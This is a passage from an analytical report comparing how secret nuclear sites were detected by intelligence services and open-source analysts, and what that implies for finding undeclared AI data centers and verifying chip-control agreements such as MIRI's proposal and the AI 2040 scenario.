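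| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | Noticed the building in 2005 or 2006, identified a reactor in spring 2007 | October 2007 | About 6 months |
| Kangson, North Korea | 2001–2002 | Noticed construction in 2007, suspected a nuclear role in 2010 | July 2018 | About 8 years |
| Yumen silo field, China | About March 2020 | Not disclosed | June 2021 | Unknown |
| Hami silo field, China | About March 2021 | Not disclosed | July 2021 | Unknown |

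Intelligence services were also often slow. Natanz was the only site whose purpose they suspected within about a year of the start of construction. They took about six years at Al Kibar and at least eight at Kangson.

### Natanz

A uranium enrichment plant spins uranium gas in linked groups of centrifuges, called cascades, to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Iran began building one at Natanz around 2001. An opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named the site at a press conference in August 2002 and is often credited with finding it.

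The nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis disputed this in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He drew on a December 2002 report by the trade journalist Mark Hibbs that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year. They had reconnaissance images and information about Iran's procurement. Around mid-2002, the United States gave the coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff examined the site in commercial satellite images.

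The opposition group correctly located the site but mistakenly described it as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. Lewis thinks someone leaked the American findings to the group. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that the evidence came from Israeli intelligence. Either way, the public tip probably came from a government originally.

The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group, then used commercial images to correct the description of the site, and released them in December 2002. ISIS judged from the buildings and other sources that a fuel fabrication plant was unlikely and that a centrifuge plant was the best guess, as it reported in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*. It was right, and Iran acknowledged the site in February 2003, according to Iran Watch's *Natanz*.

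### Fordow

In September 2009 the American, French and British leaders announced that Iran was building another enrichment plant, inside a mountain near Qom. According to Bowen, Dover and Goodman in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, Iran had just mentioned the plant to the IAEA in a short, vague letter, after realising that foreign intelligence services had found it.

Those services had been looking at the right mountain for years. Western officials quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* said that missiles at the site made analysts wonder what they were protecting, and that satellite images then showed heavy excavation. But the site was one of several under suspicion. A secret American intelligence estimate of 2007 mentioned no evidence of a second enrichment site, according to Global Issues' *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009).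 An American official conceded that the telling construction had appeared only in early 2009.

The tunnels alone were not enough to identify the site. Paul Brannan of ISIS, quoted in Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009), said the tunnels in the early images resembled many others that the Iranian military maintained, and that it had hundreds of them. An Iranian opposition group drew attention to the site at a press conference in December 2005, according to the journalist Gareth Porter (*Clinton Revives Dubious Charge of Covert Iranian Nuclear Site*), but no outside analyst seems to have used that hint to identify it.

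After the announcement, analysts used commercial images to work out when Iran had started building the Qom site. Brannan, in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, put the start between January 2006 and June 2007 and thought the older tunnel entrances were probably unrelated. The IAEA had bought images showing work on covered entrances from 2002 to 2004. ISIS (2009) pointed out that these were in the same place as the later, larger entrances, and said Iran should therefore produce documents explaining them.

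The earlier date now seems more likely. Israel seized a set of Iranian nuclear records in 2018, and the think tank FDD (2019) reports that they date the start of construction to as early as 2002. The records include a photograph of the plant's support facilities taken in 2004 or earlier. Brannan had correctly identified the tunnels but misjudged their purpose.

### Al Kibar

Syria's reactor is the best-documented case, because *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes the American search in detail. By 2001 American officials had information about dealings between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians, and in 2003 they judged that the dealings were probably nuclear. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region. Analysts searched satellite images of the region and found a large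 unidentified building near the Euphrates.

The building was already complete on the outside. It had no visible cooling system, heavy power supply or large vents, so the analysts could not tell what it was. In spring 2007 they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. They matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images and concluded that the building held a reactor.

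The head of Israel's foreign intelligence service briefed the White House on Syria's reactor in April 2007, according to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013). Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, later said in a speech that a foreign partner's report had first identified the reactor, but that his analysts would soon have found it anyway because Syria laid large cooling pipes to the river that spring. Lewis, who reproduced the speech in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), was suspicious of such a flattering account. Hayden's claim is plausible, but the pipes appeared only months before the reactor could have started.

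Even then, the Americans had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was for weapons, because they had not found the other parts of a weapons program. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007.

Outside analysts started looking only after the bombing. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, searched a commercial image of a long stretch of the Euphrates and found the right building about seven weeks after the bombing. It was 47 metres square and stood 780 metres from a pump station on the river bank. The image dated from 10 August, so the evidence had been on sale for some weeks before the bombing. An older picture on Google Earth did not show the pump station, and Albright and Brannan thought its absence would have made the site very difficult to interpret.

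Many experts remained unconvinced, including, according to NTI, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA. A contributor to Arms Control Wonk (2008) had argued that a reactor at the Syrian site could not be close to completion because it had no ventilation stack, and later admitted the mistake. Syria had run the ventilation along the walls, buried the power lines and put much of the building underground, according to an ISIS report described in *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008). It had also replaced cooling towers with an underground system that emptied into the river.

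### Kangson

Analysts argued for years about whether Kangson, a walled complex on the edge of Pyongyang, enriched uranium. American intelligence noticed construction there in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010, according to a source quoted in The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018). By 2010 the main building had been standing for about seven years.

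Outside analysts found the complex because someone leaked its name. In May 2018 the *Washington Post* reported a secret plant "believed to be called Kangsong". Lewis and colleagues at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, looked for places of that name on their map, but none fitted, according to Gudbergsdottir's account for the institute. At the end of June the press published the name that American intelligence used, Kangson, an old name for the town of Chollima. Lewis's team reviewed propaganda footage of North Korea's leaders visiting the area's large facilities and noticed one that never appeared. Within two weeks they had identified a site, and an American official confirmed that it was the one the intelligence agencies meant.

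That confirmed the location, but not what happened inside. In eight winter images, the main roof had no snow while nearby roofs were covered, so something inside was warm. Lewis said at the time that the team could not tell whether the site was an enrichment plant.

38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) argued that the Kangson site more likely made centrifuge parts. The building seemed to lack the air-conditioning units visible at North Korea's known enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Its windows suggested an upper floor, an odd place for centrifuges on heavy concrete mounts. A working plant should have needed 40 to 60 transfers of uranium gas cylinders a year, and the governments watching the site had reported none. Business Recorder's *Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says* reported that a source familiar with American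 intelligence had told Reuters that there were reasons to believe Kangson was enriching uranium but that the evidence was not conclusive.

North Korea largely settled the matter itself in September 2024, when state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges. *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes how analysts matched the photographs to Kangson. The IAEA now calls Kangson an enrichment facility and sees signs that a new annex began operating in January 2026. It has also found cascades on both floors of another building at Yongbyon, which weakens 38 North's argument about the upper floor. But the photographs cannot show what Kangson's main hall contained in 2003 or 2010, and no inspector has been inside.

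### How the IAEA uses satellite images

The IAEA has no spy satellites. Baker explains that its inspectors depend on tips volunteered by national intelligence agencies, along with their own limited information, to find undeclared sites. At Natanz and Fordow, they used commercial satellite images to check what others had told them, then visited the sites. They have had no access to North Korea since 2009, so they rely on images and other open sources there.

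Detection works well at a complex that everyone already watches. North Korea began a new building at Yongbyon in mid-December 2024, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. On 9 June 2025, the IAEA's director general announced that the agency was monitoring the building and that it resembled Kangson in dimensions and features. Confirming its purpose took another 14 months. The agency identified it as an enrichment plant only after state media published photographs of Kim's visit in June 2026, which it compared with satellite images from the construction period, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

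Outsiders sometimes publish first. Work on an extension to Yongbyon's older enrichment plant began in mid-September 2026, and the outside was complete by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). The news service NK Pro reported upgrades there in September, about two months before the IAEA told its board, according to Zwirko's *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (2026), published on NK Pro's sister site. The agency may well have seen the work just as early and waited for its next board meeting to report it.

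### China's missile silos

The outsiders' biggest success came in 2021. Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Lewis, searched commercial satellite images of China's northern deserts and found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, spread over roughly 1,800 square kilometres. The *Washington Post* reported the discovery on 30 June, about 15 months after work began. Less than a month later, the nuclear analysts Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen announced another field near Hami, where work had begun only about five months earlier. A third, in Inner Mongolia, became public in August.

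Eveleth does not seem to have had a leaked name or region to start from. But China had already built a few silos at a training area, so analysts knew what to look for. Builders there had put large inflatable domes over the holes, and the same domes stood in a regular grid at Yumen. The domes hid the work inside each silo, but analysts could easily count the silos from them.

US Strategic Command responded that the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along. Its commanders had been warning about China's nuclear expansion, but they had not published the location of the fields, and nobody has disclosed when American intelligence first saw the fields. The outsiders who first told the public about them were probably not the first to know.

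### What the cases support

States were clearly first at all four nuclear sites, but the comparison favors them. Outside analysts began looking for Al Kibar and Kangson only after a bombing or a leak revealed that there was something to find. Officials, who have an interest in seeming well informed, also supplied most of the dates for what intelligence services knew. More broadly, Bowen and colleagues conclude from several historical studies that the United States was wrong more often than right in predicting when a country might develop a nuclear capability.

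The evidence that human sources or intercepts came before images is mixed. At Al Kibar, information about people led analysts to the region, where they then found the building. At Fordow, analysts apparently had the site in view for years without knowing what it was, and the same may be true of Kangson. At Natanz, they combined images with procurement records. They may also have had a human source, since the United States had recruited a member of the smuggling network that sold centrifuge technology, but Lewis does not say whether that person pointed to Natanz. Published accounts also seldom reveal intercepts. The cases better support the narrower claim that analysts could find a building in images but usually needed other evidence to establish its purpose.

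Outsiders did best on large new construction in open country, but the silo fields are the only strong example. They needed help to find both Natanz, which began as two enormous holes in open ground, and Al Kibar, which stood in a desert. The silos were easier to find because they have a distinctive shape and come in large numbers, and because commercial satellite images had improved enormously by 2021. When Lewis's team looked for Kangson on Google Earth, they found no images of the site from between 2001 and 2009, the period when it was built. With today's images, outsiders might have spotted the digging at Natanz within weeks, though they might still have mistaken its purpose.

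Even with better images, analysts still need a tip about where to look. Commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometres a day, while a human analyst can review only about 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024). At that rate, one analyst would need about 1,200 days to search North Korea once.

### Limits of the comparison

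The table contains only sites that somebody found, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate from it. In 2018 The Diplomat reported that American intelligence knew of another secret North Korean enrichment site whose location was not public, and there may be others that no foreign service has found. The table also omits false alarms. In 2002 and 2003 British and American agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had active weapons programs, and their governments went to war partly on that basis.

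AI data centers would be easier to find than secret nuclear sites in one respect, because they use far more power. Syria had to hide the heat of a reactor of about 20 to 25 MW, while Amazon's data center in Indiana has about 1,000 MW of computing equipment. But a secret reactor or enrichment plant is suspicious anywhere, and few countries have more than a handful. China alone has more than 1,000 data centers, nearly all of them built for ordinary business. An analyst who found one more would still have to show that it was full of undeclared AI chips. At Kangson, outsiders took six years to settle a similar question about a building they had already found.

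## Do these results understate or overstate what states could detect?

The open-source results probably overstate how well a state could find a hidden cluster, and understate how much it could learn about one it had already found. Developers, permit offices and reporters usually told outside analysts where to look, and a state searching for an undeclared cluster would get little of that help. Once it suspected a particular building, though, it could intercept messages, recruit insiders and demand records from suppliers.

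### Why a state should do better

Wasil and colleagues list five ways a state can check on a rival without its cooperation: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They expect remote sensing to identify an unauthorised data center by its appearance and heat. The open-source record supports this for known sites but gives little reason to think it would find unknown ones. Outsiders have weaker versions of the other four methods. A research group can buy customs records, for example, but it cannot see bank transfers or offer to resettle a whistleblower abroad.

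In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies locate foreign computing by combining intercepts, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and accounting of the chip supply. IFP models this on the tracking of nuclear material, where American intelligence supports the investigations of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Monitoring devices in declared data centers would be of little use if the other side also had large undeclared ones. The devices are also immature, and by IFP's count barely 50 people in the world work on the technology. If governments reached an agreement soon, intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.

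When governments and outsiders have worked on the same case, governments have usually been ahead. They suspected all four secret nuclear sites before the public did, and the Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed before any newspaper wrote about its purchases. Governments can also afford far more analysts than Epoch AI, which has a small team.

Well-placed informants may become more valuable if, as *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues, AI makes technical intelligence cheap and widely available while flooding analysts with disinformation. But the article also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where case officers will operate, which could make informants harder to recruit.

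### Why the record is flattering

None of the nine data centers whose detection lags appear earlier was found by searching satellite images without a prior lead. Nearly all the capacity Epoch has located is in the United States, where builders file public permits, and Epoch's coverage of China is far less complete.

Openness also helped analysts correct their mistakes, for example at Prometheus and Abilene. An analyst studying an undeclared cluster would make similar mistakes and might never discover them.

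A rival might also withhold information deliberately. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will hide both its strengths and its weaknesses to make itself harder for the United States to predict. It also predicts that China will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one laboratory can nearly keep up with American ones. Clusters that big would make hiding somewhat harder, because each needs a large building and well over 100 MW of power.

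Government powers are also weaker in practice than in law. American rules require exporters to trace the final users of their chips, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) says gaps in enforcement remain and calls for stricter checks on intermediaries. FDD (2026) criticises the Commerce Department for conflicting policies. The department barred subsidiaries of Chinese buyers from purchasing key components, yet authorised exports of more advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. The authorised chips included a model that parts of China's defence industry had requested. Nvidia would have a record of such sales, but American inspectors have no general right to enter the buildings where the chips end up.

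### The bias at each stage

The two arguments carry different weight depending on the stage of the work.

| Stage | What a state adds | What a hidden site removes | Open-source results probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the building | Informants, intercepts, systematic image searches | Announcements, permits, local news | Overstate state ability |
| Identifying its purpose | Procurement intelligence, pictures from inside | The owner's statements and familiar designs | Understate it, if the state has a source |
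| Estimating its power | Sharper images, more frequent passes | Disclosed figures to check against | Overstate it slightly |
| Estimating its chips | Supplier records, insiders | The owner's identity | Could err either way |
| Judging its use | Insiders, intercepted communications | Very little | Understate it |

The bias is largest at the first stage. Outsiders learned of most of the AI sites within about four months of the first ground work. Intelligence services, despite their advantages, took from under a year to more than eight years to suspect what was being built at the nuclear sites. The comparison is rough, since most data centers are bigger than those sites and commercial images are much better now. But it suggests that a government would need much longer than four months to find a hidden cluster.

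A state could make up for some of the missing cues by using software to scan a whole region for new construction every week. No outside group appears to do this for data centers. The state would still have to work out which building sites might be AI data centers.

Secret sources can be decisive in identifying a building, as the photographs from inside Syria's reactor were. Without such a source, a state would be in roughly the same position as outsiders studying Kangson, who found a suspicious building and then argued for years about what it was.

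The value of a source is easiest to measure in chip estimates. With a limit of 100,000 H100e and the strict standard described earlier, an informant or supplier who identified the chip would reduce the smallest cluster a state could reliably catch from about 580,000 H100e to 260,000, which better pictures of the cooling units would not do.

Outsiders have learned almost nothing about what chips are computing, so a state would almost certainly learn at least as much. It might also hear about a project before it knew of any building, as the United States did in Syria.

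### False alarms in an invented search

Suppose ten of a region's 10,000 large buildings contain hidden clusters. A state scans satellite images of all 10,000 buildings with software that flags 95% of those with clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

Correct alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

Share of alarms that are correct = 9.5 ÷ 109.4 = 9%

The software rarely misclassifies a building, but ordinary buildings outnumber clusters by 999 to one, so most of its alarms are false. It also has a 40% chance of missing at least one of the ten clusters (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

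The state could not even tell from the number of alarms whether its rival was cheating. A region with no clusters would produce about 100 alarms, give or take about 10 by chance. The 109 from a region with ten clusters would be within that range.

These error rates are optimistic, since no published system appears to have achieved them across a whole region. Most real mistakes would also involve buildings that resemble AI clusters. If 200 of the 10,000 buildings were ordinary data centers and the software flagged half of them, fewer than 5% of the alarms would be correct.

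The state therefore needs other evidence to narrow the list. The table assumes that each further check keeps 90% of the real clusters and 5% of the false alarms, and that the checks' errors are independent.

| Step | Hidden clusters left | Other buildings left | Share of suspects that are clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| After the image search | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
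| After a second check | 8.6 | 5.0 | 63% |
| After a third check | 7.7 | 0.2 | 97% |

A second check is much more useful if its errors are independent of the first's. A factory that the software mistakes for a data center because of its cooling equipment will probably also look warm in a thermal image, so the thermal image adds little. If the second check removed only half of the false alarms, about 15% of the remaining suspects would be clusters. Purchase records or an informant would be more useful because they are likely to be wrong for different reasons.

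Each check also discards some real clusters, and after the third the state has lost more than two of the ten. How much certainty to demand is partly a political decision (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). A government might need 97% confidence to impose sanctions but much less to ask its rival for an explanation.

The checks also take time. If one analyst needed a week for each of the 109 suspects, a team of ten would need 11 weeks. A state that waited for cooling units to appear would have only the six to fifteen weeks' warning estimated earlier, so it would have to work quickly or use a much larger team.

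Declarations would help analysts more than better software would. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* explains that states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and that some agreements also require them to declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as neighbouring ones. An AI agreement could similarly require states to declare every large data center, whatever its purpose. Analysts could then exclude the declared ones from their search. An undeclared large data center would itself be a violation, so analysts would not have to prove which chips were inside.

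### Following chips instead of searching for buildings

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and verify compliance by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them.

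In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the coalition would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The coalition could not enforce a threshold that low with satellites. Sixteen H100s would need about 22 kW of IT power if they used as much power per chip as the first Colossus data center. Satellites can reliably detect a data center that nobody is hiding only at 10 MW or more, which is roughly 450 times as much.

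Part of MIRI's case is that only a few companies design or manufacture advanced chips, while almost anyone can put up a large building. Another part concerns distributed training, in which several sites train one model together. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described a Google DeepMind method for such training that uses the links between sites about 100 times more efficiently. Clark pointed out that much AI policy assumes monitoring large data centers is enough. If separate sites can do the work of one, a state could miss a large project even after finding every large building.

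Spreading chips out has drawbacks for the owner and does not reduce the number a project needs, so a complete chip register would still show them as missing. That is a good reason to prefer tracking chips, but the record on smuggling so far is discouraging. Even a register created tomorrow would come after millions of chips had been sold, some to buyers nobody has identified.

Baker and colleagues treat verifying declared uses of computing and showing that there are no undeclared ones as separate tasks. They propose combining six largely independent layers of verification. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. For an undeclared cluster, the chance of a miss would be higher, because a monitoring device in a declared data center can't detect chips elsewhere. If only three layers could detect the cluster, all three would miss it 12.5%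 of the time.

### The AI 2040 estimate

The most optimistic published figure comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing chips, and put all of them in data centers that each side's auditors can inspect.

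In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, cites its supplement on covert projects, which predicts that the two governments would find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centers that would be hard to hide. The governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of computing.

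| World total (H100e) | Basis | 1.5% of the total (H100e) | Equivalent number of Colossus 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | Chips sold by the end of 2025 | 300,000 | 0.2 |
| 33 million | Epoch's central coverage estimate, December 2026 | 495,000 | 0.3 |
| 50 million | Low end of Epoch's coverage range | 750,000 | 0.5 |
| 200 million | The scenario's assumption for early 2029 | 3 million | 2 |

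The 98.5% seems to come from the pessimistic end of the supplement's range. The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% interval assumes that the United States also carries out its side competently.

The supplement's range does not support Alexander's stronger claim that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of *China's* chips under inspection. China has about 10% of the world's AI computing, so 1.4% of the world total would be about 14% of China's, which would leave 86% of China's chips under American inspection.

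Customer records are the weakest part of the method. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, or 1.5% to 8% of all the AI computing power sold by then. Its central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power. For those chips, the manufacturer's records lead to a middleman instead of the final owner. Most are probably in ordinary commercial use, and an honest Chinese government could find and declare many of them, but the detection estimate is supposed to hold even if China cheats.

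Chinese companies own the records of Chinese-made chips. Auditors could count new chips as they left the factory, but for older ones they would depend on Huawei's accounts or on outside estimates, which differ widely. ChinaTalk calls the size of China's computing stock an unanswered question.

Outside estimates based on today's public data are also too imprecise to confirm that only 1.5% was missing. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from another category, which had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. Governments would not necessarily make errors this large, because chipmakers have much better figures for their own sales.

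The supplement's one-year head start may be too short as well. Restricted chips have been reaching China for at least three years, and a government that expected an agreement could begin setting some aside long before negotiations started. Those chips would be older and slower by the time of the deal, and some would have failed.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman disputes the plan's claim to be "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. He argues that the parties would still have to trust the baseline declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. The scenario moves from immature prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's chips in about three years. Yet Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started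 or is not on track.

The objection about baselines is good, but it also applies to nuclear inspections, which have been useful without being perfect. More importantly for national technical means, 98.5% is an estimate of what two governments could trace with inspectors in the factories and access to each other's data centers. A state working alone from outside would probably find less.

### How soon is soon enough?

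The IAEA applies a standard of timely detection to nuclear material, much like the one that Wasil and colleagues propose for AI. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month and of low-enriched uranium within about a year, because uranium that still needs enriching would take much longer to turn into a bomb. For a hidden cluster, the condition is:

time to find + time to confirm + time to respond < time until the cluster gives its owner a meaningful advantage

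If a state took 12 months from the first land clearing to find a cluster, 3 months to confirm it, and 6 months to agree on a response and carry it out, it would act after 21 months. The first buildings at the two Inner Mongolian sites opened 15 and 20 months after land clearing. If a training run then took 3 months, the violator would have its first model after 18 to 23 months, at about the time of the response.

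Whether that is too late depends on what the model could do. A cluster of 495,000 H100e running for 90 days at 40% of its peak speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 150 times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. If an agreement banned training runs of that size, detection after 21 months might be useless.

*AI 2040* allows far more time because it is concerned with a decisive strategic advantage. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculated that a covert project with 1.5% of the computing power would need more than a decade to gain one. A team member, commenting on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, said a covert project like this would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team estimates a roughly 10% chance that such a project would secretly reach AI that surpasses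 top human experts before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal itself will collapse or seriously weaken by then.

These figures depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a project with one-thirtieth of the leaders' computing could match their pre-deal results in about three years. This does not refute the ten-year estimate, because the project would have to go well beyond that level to gain a decisive advantage. But the estimate is plausible only if the agreement slows algorithm research as well as controlling chips, which the plan tries to do.

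Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubt that this would be enough. One expects researchers to discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another points out that governments could probably run larger covert projects than private groups and draw on better knowledge of the latest methods. Alexander partly agrees. He writes that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, no agreement between distrustful states will be possible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

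Disputes would take time too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts the plan with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect a missile launch and both sides know it. It argues that evidence of danger from AI would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts who often disagree. The essay also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling these disagreements beyond bargaining and threats. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation.

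That may be true, but a search from outside would produce ambiguous evidence. In the invented region, a state that confronted its rival after the second check would be wrong about more than a third of the buildings on its list. If the two sides had agreed beforehand on how to request an explanation or a visit, the state could ask about all 14 suspected buildings while operators were still installing chips.
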